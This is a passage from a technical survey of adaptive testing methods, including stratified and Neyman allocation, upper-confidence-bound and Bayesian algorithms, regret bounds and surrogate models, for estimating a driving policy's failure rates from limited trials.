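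The same thing happens in a milder form whenever failures are in the minority. If a sample has too few failures, its variance is low and the algorithm assigns few further trials, so the underestimate tends to persist, while an overestimate leads to more trials and gets corrected. Carpentier and colleagues noticed a related problem when outcomes are plus or minus one with equal probability. The sample variance is then largest when the estimated mean is already accurate, so the algorithm runs extra trials where they are least useful.

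Morikawa and colleagues measured how much the trap worsens estimates by simulating a model with five groups of inputs, whose error rates ranged from 2% in the largest group to 35% in the smallest. Across budgets of 100 to 2,000 labels, explore-then-commit had between 3.8 and 38 times the squared error of the oracle allocation. A greedy rule that updated its variance estimates after every label had 4.7 to 79 times the oracle's error, because a group with an estimated variance of zero never gets another label to update it. Dividing the labels equally kept the error below 1.5 times the oracle's.

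They found the same pattern with a real classifier of online comments. They divided the comments into five groups by the classifier's confidence, and its error rate ranged from 31% in the least confident group to 2% in the most confident. With 2,000 labels, the oracle gave 703 to the least confident group and the greedy rule gave it 1,506. The greedy rule's squared error was 1.8 times the oracle's with 100 labels and 34 times with 2,000. The ratio grew because the oracle kept improving with more labels, while the greedy rule gave too many of them to the least confident group.

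Continuous scores are much safer. They are almost never identical, so their sample variance is rarely zero. In another of their simulations, with outcomes spread evenly over a range, the greedy rule's squared error was three times the oracle's after a pilot of two observations per group, but within 2% of the oracle's after a pilot of five. If a robot's trials can earn partial credit, recording it may avoid much of the problem.

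### Avoiding the trap

One remedy is to force some trials in every condition. Antos and colleagues' algorithm, GAFS-MAX ("greedy allocation with forced selections for max-norm loss"), aims at the max-error target:

1. Run one trial in each condition.
2. After $t$ trials in total, find the condition with the fewest. If it has had fewer than $\sqrt{t}+1$, test it next.
3. Otherwise, test the condition with the largest estimated squared error, $\hat\sigma_i^2/n_i$.
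4. Update the variance estimates and return to step 2.

By the end of 400 trials, the quota has given every condition about 21. There is still an 81% chance that all 21 clear-day trials succeed, but this does little harm because the max-error rule requires only seven trials there. The quota also keeps rising, to about 100 trials per condition by the 10,000th trial, so the algorithm eventually corrects a false estimate of zero. A tester who wanted to estimate the average couldn't rely on this quota, since 21 clear-day trials are far fewer than the 158 that Neyman allocation calls for.

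Another remedy is to replace the estimated variance with an upper bound that is wide when a condition has had few trials. CH-AS, the first of two such algorithms by Carpentier and colleagues, starts with two trials in each condition and then always tests the condition with the largest index

$$B_i = \frac{1}{n_i}\left(\hat\sigma_i^2 + 3\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n_i}}\right).$$

The square-root term comes from the Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality, which bounds how far a sample average of outcomes between 0 and 1 is likely to differ from the true mean. The parameter $\delta$ sets how conservative the bound is, and Carpentier and colleagues use $\delta = n^{-5/2}$ for a budget of $n$ trials. With a budget of 400 trials, clear days with seven successes and no failures have an estimated variance of zero, but the margin of 3.1 gives them an index of $3.1/7$, or 0.44. Snow, with three failures in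 seven trials, has an index of 0.48, so clear days are only slightly behind and will soon get another trial.

However, the margin is so wide that the sample variances have little effect on the split. A pass-or-fail outcome can't have a variance above 0.25, yet after 100 trials in a condition the margin is still 0.82. If the sample variances were exactly right, CH-AS would divide the 400 trials almost equally, into roughly 91, 96, 105 and 108, while the ideal split is 7, 64, 150 and 179. Even with 100,000 trials, it would run about 12,800 on clear days instead of the ideal 1,770.

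B-AS, the second algorithm, uses a bound that tightens when outcomes vary little. Its index can be written as

$$B_i = \frac{1}{n_i}\left(\hat\sigma_i + 2a\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{n_i}}\right)^2,$$

where $a$ depends on the range of the outcomes and on $\delta$. If a condition has shown no variation, the margin on its variance shrinks as $1/n_i$, compared with $1/\sqrt{n_i}$ in CH-AS, so a large budget wastes fewer trials on quiet conditions. With the constants from the proof, though, B-AS also divides 400 trials almost equally, because its margin on the standard deviation after 100 trials is about 6 and the true value can't exceed 0.5. Carpentier and colleagues suggest treating $a\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)}$ as a single number to tune. For budgets of a few hundred trials, that tuning largely decides how adaptive the algorithm is.

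The same idea works for the average. MC-UCB, which Carpentier and Munos (2012) analyse in *Minimax Number of Strata for Online Stratified Sampling given Noisy Samples*, tests the condition with the largest

$$\frac{w_i}{n_i}\left(\hat\sigma_i + \frac{A}{\sqrt{n_i}}\right).$$

Suppose $A = 0.5$, which is much smaller than the theory requires, and seven trials in each condition have produced no failures on clear days, one in rain, two at night and three in snow. The indices are 0.019 for clear days, 0.015 for rain, 0.007 for night and 0.002 for snow, so the tester runs the next trial on a clear day, even though the policy has not yet failed in that condition. After two more successes on clear days, that index falls to 0.013 and the tester switches to rain.

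A Bayesian tester can avoid the trap without choosing a margin, because under a sensible prior seven successes never prove that failure is impossible. If every failure probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start, the expected variance after seven successes is 0.089. This is nine times the true value, but overestimating a variance does little harm. If the tester used such estimates from the same pilot to divide all the trials, clear days would get about 251 trials instead of 158, and the standard error of the average would be about 0.99 points instead of 0.88.

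Morikawa and colleagues' algorithm, TS-Neyman, takes this approach one trial at a time. It uses Thompson sampling to draw a random variance for each condition, then tests the condition where those draws make another trial most valuable. In the simulation where the greedy rule had up to 79 times the oracle's squared error, TS-Neyman's squared error stayed within about 15% of the oracle's.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, also pool information across conditions. They ran language models repeatedly on benchmark tasks and used the pilot results from all the tasks to set the prior for each one. If a model sometimes fails on most tasks, it probably sometimes fails on a task with a perfect pilot record too. For budgets of 8 to 64 runs per task, the variance of the benchmark score was on average 13% to 34% lower than when runs were divided equally.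 Knowing each task's true variance would have lowered it by about 60%, so much of the possible gain was lost because the variances had to be estimated.

Their method also removes the optimistic bias described above. It computes one estimate from the pilot and another from the later trials, then combines the two with weights fixed in advance. Every task gets at least one later trial. The pilot results determine how many each task gets, but they can't affect the outcomes of those trials. Both estimates are therefore unbiased, and so is their combination.

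### How finely to divide the conditions

So far the four conditions have been given, but a tester usually has to decide where one condition ends and the next begins. Statisticians call the resulting groups strata. Splitting a stratum helps when it mixes easy and hard situations. In the earlier example, rain was five-sixths drizzle, with a 2% failure rate, and one-sixth downpour, with a 50% failure rate. Splitting rain into drizzle and downpour reduces its contribution to the sum $\sum_i w_i\sigma_i$ from $0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.060$ to $0.167 \times 0.14 + 0.033 \times 0.5 = 0.040$. The best possible standard error with 400 trials falls from 0.88 points to 0.78, and about 314 trials would be enough to match the old precision.

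Splitting a condition gains nothing if the failure rate is uniform within it. If the car fails on 1% of clear-day trips on each of ten equally common routes, treating the routes as separate conditions leaves $\sum_i w_i\sigma_i$ unchanged. But the tester must now estimate ten variances from about 16 trials each. Each route has an 85% chance of showing no failures, so most routes would fall into the zero-variance trap.

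A finer division never hurts when the variances are known, but when they are unknown, each extra stratum makes the oracle allocation harder to approach. In their paper on the number of strata, Carpentier and Munos show that the best number of equal-sized strata grows roughly as $n^{d/(d+3\alpha)}$, where $d$ is the number of factors and $\alpha$ measures how smoothly outcomes change with them. If the failure probability changes at a limited rate ($\alpha = 1$) and constants are ignored, 400 trials would support about 4 strata for one factor, 11 for two and 20 for three, and 10,000 trials would support about 10, 40 and 100. These are only orders of magnitude, and a tester seldom knows $\alpha$. In their experiment on pricing a financial option, the error first fell and then rose as they added strata, as expected, and the best number was higher with 2,000 samples than with 200.

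Equal-sized strata are also wasteful if the policy's performance changes sharply in only one part of the range. In *Toward Optimal Stratification for Stratified Monte-Carlo Integration*, a later paper, Carpentier and Munos (2013) let the algorithm choose the strata during sampling. It searches a tree of possible divisions, in which each stratum can be split in half, for one that keeps performance similar within each stratum without creating too many strata. They prove that the algorithm's error is within a constant factor of the bound for MC-UCB on the best division in the tree. For the driving policy, such an algorithm might divide rain by intensity and keep clear days as one stratum.

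Testers can also group situations by predicted difficulty, for example with a classifier's confidence scores or a simulator's risk estimates. Yu and colleagues found that the ideal boundaries between groups are hard to compute and that confidence scores are uncertain. They showed that when the scores can't be trusted, groups with equal shares of the inputs are safest in the worst case.

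## What does a regret bound guarantee about a reliability estimate?

Papers on adaptive testing usually support an algorithm with a regret bound, a proof that its error exceeds the oracle allocation's by at most a certain amount. If $L_n$ is the algorithm's expected squared error after $n$ trials and $L_n^*$ is the oracle's, the estimation regret is

$$R_n = L_n - L_n^*.$$

The error can be the error in the estimated average failure rate or the largest error in any condition, depending on what the tester wants to estimate. Estimation regret shrinks as trials accumulate, whereas cumulative regret in a standard bandit problem never decreases.

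A shrinking regret is not enough to recommend an algorithm, because the oracle's own squared error falls as $1/n$. Suppose a tester always divides the trials equally among the four driving conditions. The largest squared error is then $0.25/(n/4) = 1/n$, compared with $0.56/n$ for the oracle. The regret of $0.44/n$ goes to zero, although the tester learns nothing about how to allocate trials and the error is always 79% above the oracle's. A regret bound is therefore informative only if it falls faster than $1/n$. *An active learning framework for multi-group mean estimation* (Aznag, Cummings and Elmachtoub, 2025) divides the regret by the oracle's error, which makes this easier to see. This relative regret stays at 79% under equal division and goes to zero only if the split approaches the oracle's.

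### Why the rate depends on the target

How fast regret can fall depends on what the tester wants to know and on whether some conditions hardly vary. The table omits logarithmic factors.

| Situation | Regret falls as | Reduction from 400 to 10,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Any fixed split other than the oracle's | $n^{-1}$ | 25-fold |
| Average, with some variances possibly near zero | $n^{-4/3}$ | 73-fold |
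| Failure rate in every condition | $n^{-3/2}$ | 125-fold |
| Average, with all variances well above zero | $n^{-2}$ | 625-fold |

A rough calculation gives the last two rates. After a number of trials proportional to $n$ in each condition, the estimated standard deviations are off by about $1/\sqrt n$, so the tester's split is off by about $\sqrt n$ trials. Let $n_i^*$ be the oracle's number of trials in condition $i$, and let $d_i$ be the tester's surplus or shortfall relative to $n_i^*$. The $d_i$ sum to zero because the budget is fixed.

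If the target is the largest error, some condition has a shortfall of about $\sqrt n$, and its squared error rises by

$$\frac{\sigma_i^2}{n_i^*-|d_i|}-\frac{\sigma_i^2}{n_i^*}\approx\frac{\sigma_i^2\,|d_i|}{(n_i^*)^2},$$

which is of order $\sqrt n/n^2 = n^{-3/2}$. Better estimates elsewhere can't make up for this, since only the worst condition counts.

If the target is the average, they can. The change in variance is

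$$-\sum_i \frac{w_i^2\sigma_i^2}{(n_i^*)^2}\,d_i+\sum_i\frac{w_i^2\sigma_i^2}{(n_i^*)^3}\,d_i^2+\dots$$

Under Neyman allocation, one more trial is equally valuable in every condition, so $w_i^2\sigma_i^2/(n_i^*)^2$ is the same for all conditions. The first sum is therefore a constant times $\sum_i d_i$, which is zero. The remaining squared terms are of order $n/n^3 = n^{-2}$.

In the driving example, suppose a tester runs 20 of 400 trials in the wrong conditions. If those trials were taken from snow, the largest squared error rises by about 13%. If they were moved from clear days to night, the variance of the average rises by only 1.7%. With 100 of 10,000 trials misplaced, these increases are 2.3% and 0.07%.

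### Bounds for the average

Yu and colleagues prove that explore-then-commit and an upper-confidence-bound algorithm both have regret of at most order $K\log n/n^2$ for $K$ conditions and $n$ trials. They assume that outcomes lie between 0 and 1, that there are many more trials than conditions, that no condition is vastly more common than another, and that every variance stays above some minimum. They also prove that every algorithm has regret of at least order $K/n^2$ on some problem. In their example, the conditions are equally common and have a standard deviation of one-third, and no algorithm can learn the variances precisely enough to do better. The two bounds differ only by a factor of $\log n$, which they tried and failed to remove by using narrower confidence intervals.

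Yu and colleagues don't give the constant in front of the upper bound. If that constant were 1, the bound for the driving policy with 400 trials would be 0.00015, about twice the oracle's variance. With 10,000 trials, the bound would be 12% of the oracle's variance.

Two algorithms with the same regret rate can perform very differently. In Yu and colleagues' simulation with ten conditions, the upper-confidence-bound algorithm was close to the oracle most of the time, while explore-then-commit was close to uniform sampling. Explore-then-commit also did far worse than the oracle in Morikawa and colleagues' simulation, even though its regret bound is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible.

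The assumption of a minimum variance matters when a policy is reliable, because a condition with few failures has a variance close to zero. Carpentier and Munos prove that without this assumption, every algorithm has a regret of at least order $K^{1/3}n^{-4/3}$ on some problem, and that MC-UCB matches this rate up to a logarithmic factor.

A case with two equally common conditions shows where the slower rate comes from. The policy fails half the time in the first condition and with a small probability $p$ in the second. Neyman allocation gives the second condition about $2n\sqrt p$ of the $n$ trials, which produce about $2np^{3/2}$ failures. If $p$ is near $n^{-2/3}$, that is about two failures, however large $n$ is. A tester who sees two failures can't tell whether the true rate is half or twice the observed one, so the number of trials they assign to that condition may be wrong by a constant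 factor. This error raises the variance by a constant fraction of the condition's contribution, which is proportional to $\sqrt p/n$, or $n^{-4/3}$ for this $p$.

With 400 trials, $n^{-2/3}$ is about 1.8%, close to the clear-day failure rate of 1%. Neyman allocation puts 158 trials on clear days, where the tester would expect only 1.6 failures, so the driving example is near the hard case. With 10,000 trials the tester would expect about 40 clear-day failures, and the $n^{-2}$ rate would be a better guide.

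Yu and colleagues remark that their main results hold even without a minimum variance. That is reasonable for one fixed problem and a large enough budget, but it can't be true of a single bound that covers every problem, because such a bound would contradict Carpentier and Munos's bound.

### Bounds for the worst condition

For the largest error in any condition, Carpentier and colleagues give a bound with explicit constants. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and there are at least five trials per condition, the regret of CH-AS, their simpler upper-confidence-bound algorithm, is at most

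$$\frac{39\sqrt{\log n}}{n^{3/2}\lambda_{\min}^{5/2}}+\frac{2900\,(\log n)^{3/2}}{n^2\lambda_{\min}^{11/2}}\left(1+\frac{1}{S^{5/2}}\right).$$

Here $S$ is the sum of the variances, and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest variance share, which is the smallest fraction of trials the oracle gives any condition. In the driving example, $S$ is 0.56, and clear days have the smallest share, $0.0099/0.56 \approx 0.018$.

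With 400 trials, the leading term of the bound is about 287 and the other term is about 6 billion. The squared error of a probability can't exceed 1, so the bound is useless with so few trials. The larger term falls faster as $n$ grows, but the whole bound doesn't drop below 1 until about 71 million trials.

CH-AS performs much better than this. As the previous section showed, it would divide the 400 trials almost equally if its variance estimates were right. Its largest squared error would then be about 0.0023, compared with 0.0014 for the oracle, so its regret would be about 0.0009. A tester can also get a much stronger guarantee, without any theorem, by dividing the 400 trials equally. Every squared error is then at most 0.0025, because no pass-or-fail outcome has a variance above 0.25.

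The bound grows quickly as the smallest variance share shrinks. If the car failed on 0.1% of clear-day trips instead of 1%, that share would fall about tenfold and the leading term would rise about 300-fold, to roughly 85,000. The guarantee therefore gets weaker as the policy gets more reliable, even though the oracle needs fewer trials on clear days.

Part of this dependence comes from the wide margin in CH-AS, which makes it test low-variance conditions too often. Carpentier and colleagues conjecture that CH-AS would run about $n^{2/3}$ trials in a condition with no variance, where one would be enough. For B-AS, they bound how far the split of trials can be from the oracle's without using $\lambda_{\min}$, but $\lambda_{\min}$ reappears when they convert that result into a bound on squared error. They could remove it only for normally distributed outcomes, because the sample mean and sample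 variance are then independent.

Aznag and colleagues improve the constants and remove the smallest share altogether. For their algorithm, Variance-UCB, the relative regret is at most about

$$4\sqrt3\,\frac{\lVert c\rVert_2}{\lVert\sigma\rVert_2}\sqrt{\frac{K\log n}{n}},$$

where $\lVert\sigma\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the variances, and $\lVert c\rVert_2$ is the same quantity for a set of known constants that limit how fast the estimates of $\sigma_i$ can go wrong. With $c_i=\sqrt2$, a standard choice for outcomes between 0 and 1, the bound is 640% at 400 trials. It falls below the 79% of equal division at about 48,000 trials, ignoring lower-order terms. (The paper's table of required sample sizes is more optimistic than its formula. For three groups with bell-curve outcomes and a relative regret of 10%, it lists 960 trials, while the formula gives about 29,500.)

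Aznag and colleagues present this as the answer to an open question from Carpentier and colleagues about the smallest variance. But Carpentier and colleagues bound the actual squared error, while Aznag and colleagues bound the expected value of $\sigma_i^2/n_i$, which equals the squared error only if the number of trials doesn't depend on the outcomes. Yu and colleagues, as well as Carpentier and Munos, use the same substitute for the average.

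For pass-or-fail outcomes, the actual expected squared error can be much larger than the average of $\sigma^2/n$. Suppose a car fails in snow half the time. A tester runs two snow trials and adds two more only if the first two disagree, because two matching outcomes suggest no variation. The average of $\sigma^2/n$ is 0.094, but the actual expected squared error is 0.141, which is 50% higher. The error is higher because the tester stops early only when the estimated failure rate is 0 or 1, the values furthest from the true rate. Low regret in $\sigma^2/n$ therefore doesn't rule out this kind of error.

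Carpentier and colleagues knew of no lower bound for the largest error. Aznag, Cummings and Elmachtoub (2026), in *A Complexity Measure for Active Learning in Multi-group Mean Estimation*, prove the first general one, again for $\sigma_i^2/n_i$. The relative regret has to be at least of order

$$\sqrt{\frac Kn}\,\sqrt{\sum_i\frac{H_i}{C_i}},$$

which amounts to $n^{-3/2}$ once multiplied by the oracle's error. $H_i$ is close to the oracle's share of trials for condition $i$, except that it shrinks if that condition dominates the others. $C_i$ measures how clearly a small relative change in the variance would show up in the outcomes. It is 1/4 for a bell curve and $\sigma_i^2/(2(1-4\sigma_i^2))$ for pass-or-fail outcomes. (The paper's table prints $\sigma_i^2$ for the pass-or-fail case, but its own lemma gives the formula used here.)

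In the driving example, $C_i$ is only 0.005 for clear days, because a tester has to wait a long time for enough failures to estimate the failure rate. For snow, $C_i$ is infinite, because $p(1-p)$ barely changes when $p$ is near one-half. Clear days get under 2% of the oracle's trials but contribute 58% of the sum. As their failure rate goes to zero, their contribution rises only from 3.4 to about 3.6, so the lower bound doesn't support a penalty as steep as $\lambda_{\min}^{-5/2}$. That penalty probably comes more from the algorithm and its proof than from the difficulty of the problem.

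### Choosing among unbiased estimators

One estimation problem does reduce to an ordinary bandit. In *Adaptive Monte Carlo via Bandit Allocation*, Neufeld, György and colleagues (2014) consider several estimators that are all correct on average but have different, unknown variances. For example, a tester could estimate the overall failure rate from random trips in deployment, with a variance of 0.057 per trip. The tester could also pick one of the four conditions with equal probability and weight each failure by four times that condition's share of deployment. This estimate is also unbiased, with a variance of 0.040 per trip. A tester who doesn't know the failure probabilities can't tell in advance which method has the lower variance.

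Suppose the tester averages all $n$ results, of which $T_k$ come from estimator $k$ with variance $V_k$. Results from different trials are independent, so the cross terms cancel and the expected squared error is $\sum_k \mathbb E[T_k]V_k/n^2$, even if the tester chooses each estimator based on earlier results. Using the best estimator throughout would give $V^*/n$. The difference, multiplied by $n^2$, is

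$$n^2\left(L_n-\frac{V^*}{n}\right)=\sum_k \mathbb E[T_k]\,(V_k-V^*).$$

This is exactly the cumulative regret of a bandit that loses $V_k-V^*$ whenever it pulls arm $k$. The tester can't observe a variance directly, but can assign each result $X$ a reward of $-X^2$. Arm $k$'s average reward is then $-(V_k+\mu^2)$, where $\mu$ is the mean that all the estimators share, so the estimator with the highest average reward has the lowest variance.

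Standard bandit algorithms and their bounds then apply unchanged. If the variances differ by fixed amounts, algorithms such as UCB1 use the worse estimators only about $\log n$ times, which adds about $\log n/n^2$ to the squared error. In the example, using random trips for 50 of 400 trials would raise the squared error by about 5%. If the variances can be arbitrarily close, the worst-case increase in squared error is of order $\sqrt K\,n^{-3/2}$.

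As Yu and colleagues point out, the reduction doesn't cover how to divide trials among conditions. A snow trial alone gives a biased estimate of the average failure rate, and the best plan mixes conditions rather than using a single arm. Neufeld and colleagues also require every estimator to be unbiased, so their method doesn't apply to choosing between road tests and a cheap simulator whose failure rate is slightly wrong.

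Their worst-case rate helps explain why bounds for an average can differ. When the best plan uses only one estimator, every trial of another estimator adds a loss that no gain elsewhere cancels. The calculation that gave $n^{-2}$ depends on such cancellation. The papers that introduced SPEED, an algorithm that predicts outcomes from features, and SaVeR, which limits harm during testing, state lower bounds of order $n^{-3/2}$ for estimating a policy's average outcome. For separate conditions with fixed variances well above zero and no safety limit, a lower bound of that order would contradict Yu and colleagues' smaller upper bound. The results are compatible only if the hard cases behind the lower bounds violate Yu and colleagues' assumptions, for instance because some variances shrink with the budget or because the best plan leaves some options untested.

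### Neyman regret

A related line of work comes from experiments that compare two treatments, such as the new and old versions of a car's software. Let $\pi_t$ be the probability that the tester gives trip $t$ the new version, and let $y_t(1)$ and $y_t(0)$ be the outcomes that the trip would have under the new and old versions. With inverse-probability weighting, the trip's contribution to the variance of the estimated difference is, apart from a term that the tester can't influence,

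$$f_t(\pi_t)=\frac{y_t(1)^2}{\pi_t}+\frac{y_t(0)^2}{1-\pi_t}.$$

The Neyman regret after $T$ trips is $\sum_t f_t(\pi_t)-\min_\pi\sum_t f_t(\pi)$, which compares the adaptive design with the best single probability in hindsight. Dividing it by $T^2$ gives the excess variance, so regret of order $\log T$ means excess variance of order $\log T/T^2$.

For example, suppose the new version fails on 2.5% of trips and the old one on 10%. The best design gives the new version a third of the trips, which makes the average $f_t$ 0.225. An even split has an average of 0.250, so its regret grows by 0.025 per trip and reaches 250 after 10,000 trips.

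In 2023, Dai, Gradu and Harshaw proposed a design whose regret grows roughly as $\sqrt T$, and they conjectured that this was the best possible rate. Two later results reach $\log T$ under stronger assumptions. In *Logarithmic Neyman Regret for Adaptive Estimation of the Average Treatment Effect* (2024), Neopane, Ramdas and Singh assume that outcomes are independent draws between 0 and 1. Their algorithm uses the treatment probability that looks best on the data so far, but keeps it at least $\tfrac12t^{-1/3}$ away from 0 and 1 to guard against a version of the zero-variance trap.

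If failures are rare, the limit may be needed for a long time. Neopane and colleagues bound how long, and for the two software versions their formula gives about 11,000 trips, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The logarithmic rate is a poor guide to much shorter tests.

*Stronger Neyman Regret Guarantees for Adaptive Experimental Design* (Noarov and colleagues) proves a nearly logarithmic rate without assuming that outcomes are random draws, so conditions may drift during the test. But the result requires $y_t(0)^2+y_t(1)^2$ to stay above a fixed positive minimum on every trip. If a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0, the sum is 0 whenever both versions would succeed, which is the case on most trips. Scoring successes as $-1$ would satisfy the requirement, but both squares would then always be 1, the best design would always be an even split, and the estimated difference in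 failure rates would have about four times the variance.

*Sigmoid-FTRL* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) shows that an assumption of this kind is necessary. The paper studies designs that also use regression predictions. It proves that if outcomes may arrive in any order and only their averages are bounded, the regret of any design must grow at least as fast as $\sqrt T$ on some sequences. A tester who expects the weather or traffic to change during the test therefore gets a weaker guarantee than one who can treat trips as independent draws.

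### Competing with the best design in each context

Using the same probability of assigning the new version on every trip can work well in common conditions but poorly in rare ones. Suppose the figures above describe clear days, but in snow the new version fails on 40% of trips and the old one on 10%. The best design for snow gives the new version two-thirds of the trips, with an average $f_t$ of 0.90. The clear-day probability of one-third raises that average to 1.35, which makes the comparison in snow noisier. If only 2% of trips are in snow, the difference of 0.45 adds only 0.009 per trip to the overall regret.

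In the multigroup regret used by Noarov and colleagues, the tester lists groups of trips in advance, such as "snow" and "night", and measures regret within each group against the best fixed probability for that group. Groups may overlap, so a snowy night counts in both. Their design keeps the regret in every group to about $\sqrt T$ over $T$ total trips, ignoring logarithms. This bound is weak for rare conditions. If 200 of 10,000 trips are in snow, a regret of $\sqrt{10{,}000}=100$ would average 0.5 per snow trip, slightly more than the 0.45 per trip that the right probability saves.

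*Semiparametric Efficiency in Sequential Experiments* (2026) instead lets the best probabilities vary with the full context $x$. They minimize $\sum_a m_a(x)/e_a$, where $e_a$ is the probability of choosing option $a$ and $m_a(x)$ is that option's average squared outcome in context $x$. The paper proves that errors in the estimated $m_a(x)$ raise this sum above its minimum only in proportion to their squares, as in the calculation for a weighted average. The proof requires every $m_a(x)$ to exceed a positive constant. For pass-or-fail outcomes, $m_a(x)$ is the failure probability, so the guarantee weakens for an option that almost never fails in some context.

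These results all concern the difference between two treatments, so they apply most directly to comparing two software versions. With a small change, they also apply to one policy in two conditions. If the "outcomes" are $w_1$ for a failure in one condition and $-w_2$ for a failure in the other, the difference between their averages is $w_1p_1+w_2p_2$, the policy's overall failure rate. The minus sign doesn't affect $f_t$, which uses only squares. With more conditions, the quantity to minimise becomes $\sum_i w_i^2p_i/q_i$, where $q_i$ is the chance of testing condition $i$. Chen and colleagues note that researchers have studied sums of this form to speed up the training of machine-learning models, and that their own technique gives a $\sqrt T$ regret for such sums. The logarithmic results for two treatments don't automatically extend to more than two conditions.

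### Intervals and poor oracles

Even when regret is zero, a tester doesn't know how far a particular estimate may be from the truth. The oracle's standard error in the driving example is 0.88 percentage points, but it depends on variances that the tester doesn't know, and it describes an average over many repetitions of the test. There is a 20% chance that the oracle's 158 clear-day trials would include no failures, which would make the apparent standard error for clear days zero. To get a valid confidence interval for their design, Chen and colleagues also had to prove that its estimates approximately follow a bell curve in large samples and that their variance estimate is not systematically too small.

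Regret also doesn't measure error that comes from the oracle's own conditions, shares and estimator. In the example with two unbiased estimators, the better one has a standard error of 1.00 points after 400 trials, so a bandit that picked it every time would have no regret but a larger standard error than Neyman allocation. Regret also excludes the precision that the oracle loses if it treats drizzle and downpour as one condition.

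A wrong operational profile can do more harm than either. If snow actually makes up 6% of trips and clear days 66%, the true failure rate is 8.1%, but the oracle's estimate still centres on 6.1%, and an algorithm with no regret would converge to the same value.

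## How can trials in some conditions predict performance in others?

Dividing trials among separate conditions works for four conditions but becomes impractical when several factors combine. If a tester describes driving by five factors, such as rain, light, fog, traffic and road type, with ten values each, there are 100,000 conditions. At one minute per trial, testing each condition once would take 69 days without a break, and one trial would reveal very little about a condition's failure probability.

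The tester therefore has to use trials in one condition as evidence about similar conditions. In active testing, a statistical model called a surrogate model does this by predicting performance in untried conditions. Every surrogate model assumes something about how performance changes from one condition to the next, and its predictions can be badly wrong if that assumption is false.

### Linear models and optimal design

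The simplest surrogate describes condition $i$ by a list of $d$ numbers $x_i$, called its features, and assumes that the failure probability is a weighted sum of them, $\theta^\top x_i$, with unknown weights $\theta$. Suppose the features are a constant, an indicator for rain and an indicator for night. If the car fails on 1% of clear-day trips, 10% of rainy-day trips and 30% of clear-night trips, the model predicts $10 + 30 - 1 = 39$% for rainy nights. With 100 trials in each of the three tested conditions, this prediction has a standard error of 5.6 percentage points. Estimating the failure probability directly from 100 trials on rainy nights would give a standard error of 4.9 points.

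But if rain and darkness worsen each other's effects and the true failure rate is 60%, the prediction stays 21 points too low however many trials the tester runs. Liao and colleagues found that effects did roughly add up for their robot. Changing the camera viewpoint and the table height together lowered its score by about the sum of the separate drops. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one robot policy and three factors.

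An additive model of the five-factor example, with an indicator for each value of each factor, has $1 + 5 \times 9 = 46$ weights to estimate instead of 100,000 separate failure probabilities.

Outcomes vary more in some conditions than in others, so the tester estimates $\theta$ by weighted least squares, which divides each squared error by the outcome variance $\sigma_i^2$. If $b_i$ is the fraction of trials in condition $i$, the estimated average failure rate has variance

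$$\frac1n\,\bar x^\top A(b)^{-1}\bar x,\qquad A(b)=\sum_i b_i\,\frac{x_ix_i^\top}{\sigma_i^2},\qquad \bar x=\sum_i w_ix_i .$$

An optimal design is the set of fractions $b_i$ that minimises a quantity like this one. *SPEED* (Mukherjee, Xie and colleagues, 2024) derives this version for estimating a policy's average outcome. Its arms are the actions open to a policy, but the mathematics is the same for conditions and their shares of deployment. A tester who wants accurate predictions for every condition would choose a G-optimal design, which minimises the largest prediction error across conditions.

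The best design for estimating reliability in one condition may include no trials in that condition. Suppose the car's failure probability rises in a straight line from 1% in clear air to 49% in dense fog, and the tester wants to estimate it at half density, where it is 25%. Running 100 trials in half-density fog gives a standard error of 4.3 points. Running 17 trials in clear air and 83 in dense fog, then averaging the two failure rates, gives a standard error of 3.0 points. This second design is optimal only if the line really is straight, and it cannot reveal a bend because it has no trials between the two ends.

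If every condition has its own feature, nothing is shared and the best design is Neyman allocation. (Mukherjee and colleagues print fractions proportional to $w_i^2\sigma_i^2$ for this case, but minimising their own formula gives $w_i\sigma_i$.)

### SPEED

The best design depends on the variances, which the tester doesn't know. SPEED assumes that they also follow from the features, as $\sigma_i^2 = x_i^\top\Sigma x_i$ for an unknown matrix $\Sigma$. It then works like explore-then-commit:

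1. Spend $\sqrt n$ of the $n$ trials on a few conditions that cover the main directions in which features vary.
2. Fit $\theta$ by ordinary least squares, and fit $\Sigma$ to the squared errors that remain.
3. Compute the best design as if the estimated $\Sigma$ were correct.
4. Run the other trials according to that design, and estimate $\theta$ from them by weighted least squares.

With 400 trials, the exploration phase has only 20. If four conditions share these equally, the five clear-day trials have a 95% chance of all succeeding, and the estimated variance for clear days could then be zero. The fit of $\Sigma$ does not prevent this, so a tester of a reliable policy would have to add a safeguard like those for separate arms.

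Mukherjee and colleagues prove that SPEED's regret is at most of order $d^3n^{-3/2}$, ignoring logarithmic factors and the ratio of the largest variance to the smallest. They compare this with bounds of order $K n^{-3/2}$ for algorithms that treat $K$ conditions as separate arms, so sharing information across conditions improves the bound when $d^3$ is less than $K$. In the five-factor example, $d^3$ is only slightly less than $K$, since $46^3$ is 97,336. If each factor is instead modeled as a single number with a linear effect, $d$ is 6 and $d^3$ is 216.

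The theorem also requires a budget of order $d^4$ times the square of that variance ratio. With six features and the variances of the driving example, this is more than 800,000 trials, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. As with the bounds for separate arms, the rate therefore gives little information about a test of a few hundred trials.

Their lower bound is of order $d^2n^{-3/2}$, also up to logarithms. This is a factor of $d$ below the upper bound, but the two aren't directly comparable because the lower bound applies to a slightly different regret, which leaves out the error from using estimated variances in the final fit. They conjecture that this regret is never larger than SPEED's. The factor $d^2$ reflects the roughly $d^2$ unknown entries of $\Sigma$. A tester with pass-or-fail outcomes can avoid estimating these entries, because the variance, $p_i(1-p_i)$, follows directly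 from the predicted failure probability.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process replaces the straight line with the weaker assumption that similar conditions have similar performance. It treats the policy's expected scores $f(x)$ in all conditions as jointly normal, with a covariance $k(x,x')$, called the kernel, that falls as two conditions become less alike. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

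$$k(x,x') = s^2\exp\Big(-\sum_j\frac{(x_j-x_j')^2}{2\ell_j^2}\Big).$$

Here $s$ is the typical size of the variation in performance, and the length scale $\ell_j$ is roughly how far factor $j$ has to change before performance becomes hard to predict. Liao and colleagues fitted a separate length scale to each factor. A factor with little effect gets a long length scale, so a trial at one of its values helps predict performance at all the others.

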